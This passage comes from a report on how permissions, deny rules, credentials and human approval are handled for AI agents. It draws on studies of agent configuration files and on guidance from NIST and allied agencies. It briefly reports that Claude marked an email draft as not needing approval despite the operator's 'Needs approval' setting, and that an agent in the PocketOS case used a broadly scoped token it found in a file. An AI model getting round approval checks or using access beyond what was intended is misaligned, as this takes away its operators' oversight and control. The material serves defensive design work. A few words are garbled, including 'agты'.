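An operator who chooses "Needs approval" expects a person to decide, but a data field in the request showed that Claude had marked the email draft as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool. They explain that a model had reviewed the action, but this is less certain because it rests partly on the chatbot's own account of what happened.

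Cowork's folder access is a clear example of standing access. A new session starts without it, but old sessions stay in the app's history and still have it when the user reopens them. To remove it permanently, users had to change the operating system's settings or uninstall the app.

These observations cover five products over a few weeks, and the companies may have changed the products since. Most of the commercial assistants let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research and found that only six, including Progent and MiniScope, clearly allowed this.

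### What public repositories contain

In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) used text patterns to search agты' configuration files in 10,008 public GitHub repositories for declared permissions, meaning lists of the tools an agent may use. Madatha found 37 matches and discarded six as false, which left 31 among 6,145 files, or 0.5%. By comparison, 33% of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and releases automatically, declared permissions.

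Only 846 of the 10,008 repositories contained any agent configuration, so the agent figure is less reliable than the total number of repositories makes it look. Even if all 31 matches came from different repositories, they would cover 3.7% of those 846.

The 0.5% is also a share of files, many of which were never meant to hold permissions, including instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Claude Code reads its permission rules from a settings file, so a project with one settings file and nine instruction files could declare all its permissions properly and still score only 10%. The search was for lists of allowed tools, so it may have missed files that contain only deny rules.

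Madatha calls the result indicative for a different reason. GitHub Actions has a standard permissions block, which is much easier to find, but coding agents have no common syntax for permissions, so the patterns can easily miss a real declaration or match unrelated text. With only 31 matches, a few such errors change the percentage noticeably. Still, the true share would reach 1% only if the search had missed half of all declarations, so lists of allowed tools do seem to be rare in these files. The paper also proposes a tool for managing such files, which gave Madatha a reason to look for a gap.

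Deny rules are easier to find. Chen and Lin counted 24,453 public repositories with deny lists for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex. The Codex count may be low partly because Codex originally had no deny lists for shell commands. These counts don't show what share of projects use deny lists, but they do show that thousands of developers have set them up. Most of the lists that Chen and Lin examined didn't fully block what they were meant to block.

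Neither study had access to settings that people keep in their home directories or that an administrator sends to every laptop, so companies that restrict their agents centrally would be missing from both counts. In Anthropic's usage data, which includes private work, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. This shows that people do edit permission settings, but an allow rule loosens control by removing a prompt.

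### Written rules with no matching setting

Many developers write their restrictions in prose instead of using permission settings. According to *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers found that most repositories configure their coding agents only with instruction files. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, tested whether permission settings could have enforced such restrictions.

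Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 sentences or lines with words such as "must", "never" and "do not". Using a language model, Yan classed 870 of them as security rules and assessed whether Claude Code had a built-in control for each. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the 4,661 without seeing the model's output, and Yan used their labels to estimate the overall share.

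A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, needed no extra code and didn't block many safe actions. For example, denying every commit would keep secrets out of commits, but it wouldn't count because it would also block safe commits.

| Rule in the file | Is there a matching control? |
|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` (a command that releases a package) | yes, a deny rule for that command |
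| Do not run `rails credentials` | yes, a deny rule for that command |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | no, because the controls can't read what is in a commit |
| Never put customer secrets in logs | no, because something has to judge what counts as a secret |

By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a match (95% interval, 2.6% to 6.7%), and by the loosest, about 16% did. Settings alone therefore could not have enforced most of these rules. Developers could enforce some of the unmatched rules with added code, such as a program that scans each commit for secrets. Yan excluded such programs, so the figures cover only what developers can enforce without programming.

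The files came from the first 1,000 results of a GitHub search. In a sample of 50 files that a practitioner read in full, the extraction caught only about two-thirds of the security rules. The true share could differ somewhat, but missing a third of the rules is unlikely to have reduced a large majority to 4% or 16%.

Likewise, rules could enforce only some of the invoice task's limits. A deny rule could enforce "Never change bank details" if the finance system has a separate tool for changing them. A rule in Claude Code's settings file couldn't enforce "Email only the customer's address on file", because it can't check the recipient.

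Yan compares the instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to a channel that developers can only write to. A program that doesn't compile produces an error message, but neither Claude Code nor the file shows whether anything will enforce a given instruction. A fairly simple improvement would be for Claude Code to mark each rule in the file that no control enforces.

### Evidence from inside companies

None of these counts covers the finance and support agents that companies run on their own systems. No independent survey seems to have measured how many companies let agents share credentials or keep standing access, or how many set agents' permissions to expire, and the available evidence is mostly testimony.

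The most useful account is *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. It draws on public comments about NIST's plans for agent identity and on talks with people who build or deploy agents. Fisher and Galluzzo write that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own personal or company credentials. Developers often use long-lived keys because they are the fastest way to get a prototype working, then leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many agents exist only briefly, but some people who deploy them don't realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

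The post gives no percentages and its commenters were self-selected, so it can show that these practices occur but not how common they are. The PocketOS case fits the description closely, because the agent there found a long-lived, broadly scoped token in a file.

Security vendors report the same problem, but they profit from concern about it. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, says that agents commonly have excessive permissions, especially when they use an employee's credentials. He would ask whether an agent's permissions disappear when its work is finished. That is a useful question for operators even if they doubt his prediction of critical incidents.

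### What official bodies recommend

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In its 1 May notice, CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, lists risks including privilege escalation, where an agent gains more authority than its operator intended. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the guidance recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity, with tightly scoped privileges and continuous verification.

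The guidance also advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. This is sound advice for the invoice task. If a clerk always wants the total sent to the address on file, an ordinary program can do it without a model, and the operator doesn't need to worry about planted instructions.

NIST has moved more slowly and has yet to finish a guideline on the subject. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that consists largely of questions, including whether the data that identifies an agent should last only as long as its task or stay fixed, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a conference talk, reports that the paper received over 600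 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as still planned. NIST's page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and invites more.

Fisher and Galluzzo don't think companies should wait. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and using short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work for only one service. They point to existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, DPoP to guard against stolen tokens, and Rich Authorization Requests for finer permissions. An operator who followed this advice would have most of what the invoice task needs for T and the deadline, but the post doesn't cover explicit prohibitions, so the operator would have to add D separately.

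### Whether a person should approve each step

At a discussion in Washington on 21 October, two US officials disagreed about how much to rely on human approval (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He would have agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

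A simple calculation illustrates Rojas's doubt. If a department sends 200 invoice totals a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each email, the checks take 100 minutes a day. A department could manage that for one kind of task, but not if every lookup and every other job needed the same attention. The person would also check less carefully over time. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and NIST's specialists compare the problem to attacks that send a person one login request after another until they approve one without thinking.

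Reporting back has a drawback too, because a person learns about an email to the wrong address only after the agent has sent it. Monitoring can limit further mistakes but can't undo the first. Phogat is right about serious, irreversible actions, such as a large payment to a new account. For routine work, Rojas has the better case, as long as the privileges are narrow. If the agent can send a total only to the address on file, a person has little left to check.

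NIST's post also mentions having the user approve a "flight plan" for the whole job before it starts. A clerk would then approve one plan for invoice 1042 instead of three separate calls. The approval would be of little use unless an enforcement point blocked calls outside the plan, and the agent would have to ask for approval again whenever the work changed.

At the same discussion, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal wanted employees to have a kill switch for their agents. A switch that only revokes a self-contained token may not take effect until the token expires.

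### Why narrow permissions are hard to adopt

Using an employee's existing account is the easiest way to start, because the agent can immediately do everything the employee can, and nobody has to set up a new identity or decide what the agent may do. But R becomes the employee's entire access, and the logs record the agent's actions under the employee's name. A rule against agents changing bank details can't work, because the finance system can't recognise the agent. Rojas said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges or roles, and Scott takes the same view.

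Separate identities are harder to introduce for agents that run on employees' own machines, because the company has no central place to manage them. NIST's post suggests running these agents in a sandbox. The company has little or no control over customers' agents, and an agent that signs in with its user's password may look just like the user.

An agent with its own identity can still be restricted only as far as the application allows. The operator may know that the job needs one invoice and one recipient, but Solace's roles control access only at the level of the agent and most of its tools, and many API keys give access to everything a service offers. The operator can build a narrower tool, such as the email tool that accepts only an invoice number, but a programmer has to do this for each kind of job, and somebody has to maintain the tool.

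Rules also need updating, but often don't get it. In Madatha's study, 58% of the agent configuration files had never changed after their first version, although half were at most about four months old. About 10% of all the configuration files in the study, including those for GitHub Actions, were exact copies of files in independent repositories. A copied rule may name tools that the new project doesn't have and omit tools that it uses.

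It can be hard to know which rules apply. The usual Databricks command for listing grants, `SHOW GRANTS`, leaves out DENY rules, so an administrator who relies on it can believe that somebody has access they don't have. Solace's permissions are case-sensitive, so a grant for `agent:orchestrator:invoke` doesn't apply to an agent called `Orchestrator`. After finishing the labelling, Yan found that the study's own table of Claude Code controls said one setting limits access to directories, when it actually extends access. Yan also notes that a list of allowed network domains blocks nothing in Claude Code's sandbox unless the developer turns on a strict setting or an administrator locks the list. A developer could easily write the list and wrongly assume that it was working.

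The people who manage permissions often don't know what a job requires. Scott says that a security chief can assess risks but may not know whether a particular dataset suits a business task, while the data's owners do. Writing T properly therefore takes time from both. For the invoice task, only someone in finance would know that a total may depend on a credit note.

Narrow permissions also fail more visibly than broad ones. ServiceNow warns that an agent will not run if its user meets the conditions for the agent but not for one of its tools. Noyan's gate left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed. An employee whose agent stops will complain the same day, and the quickest fix is a broader role, which gives the agent more standing access.
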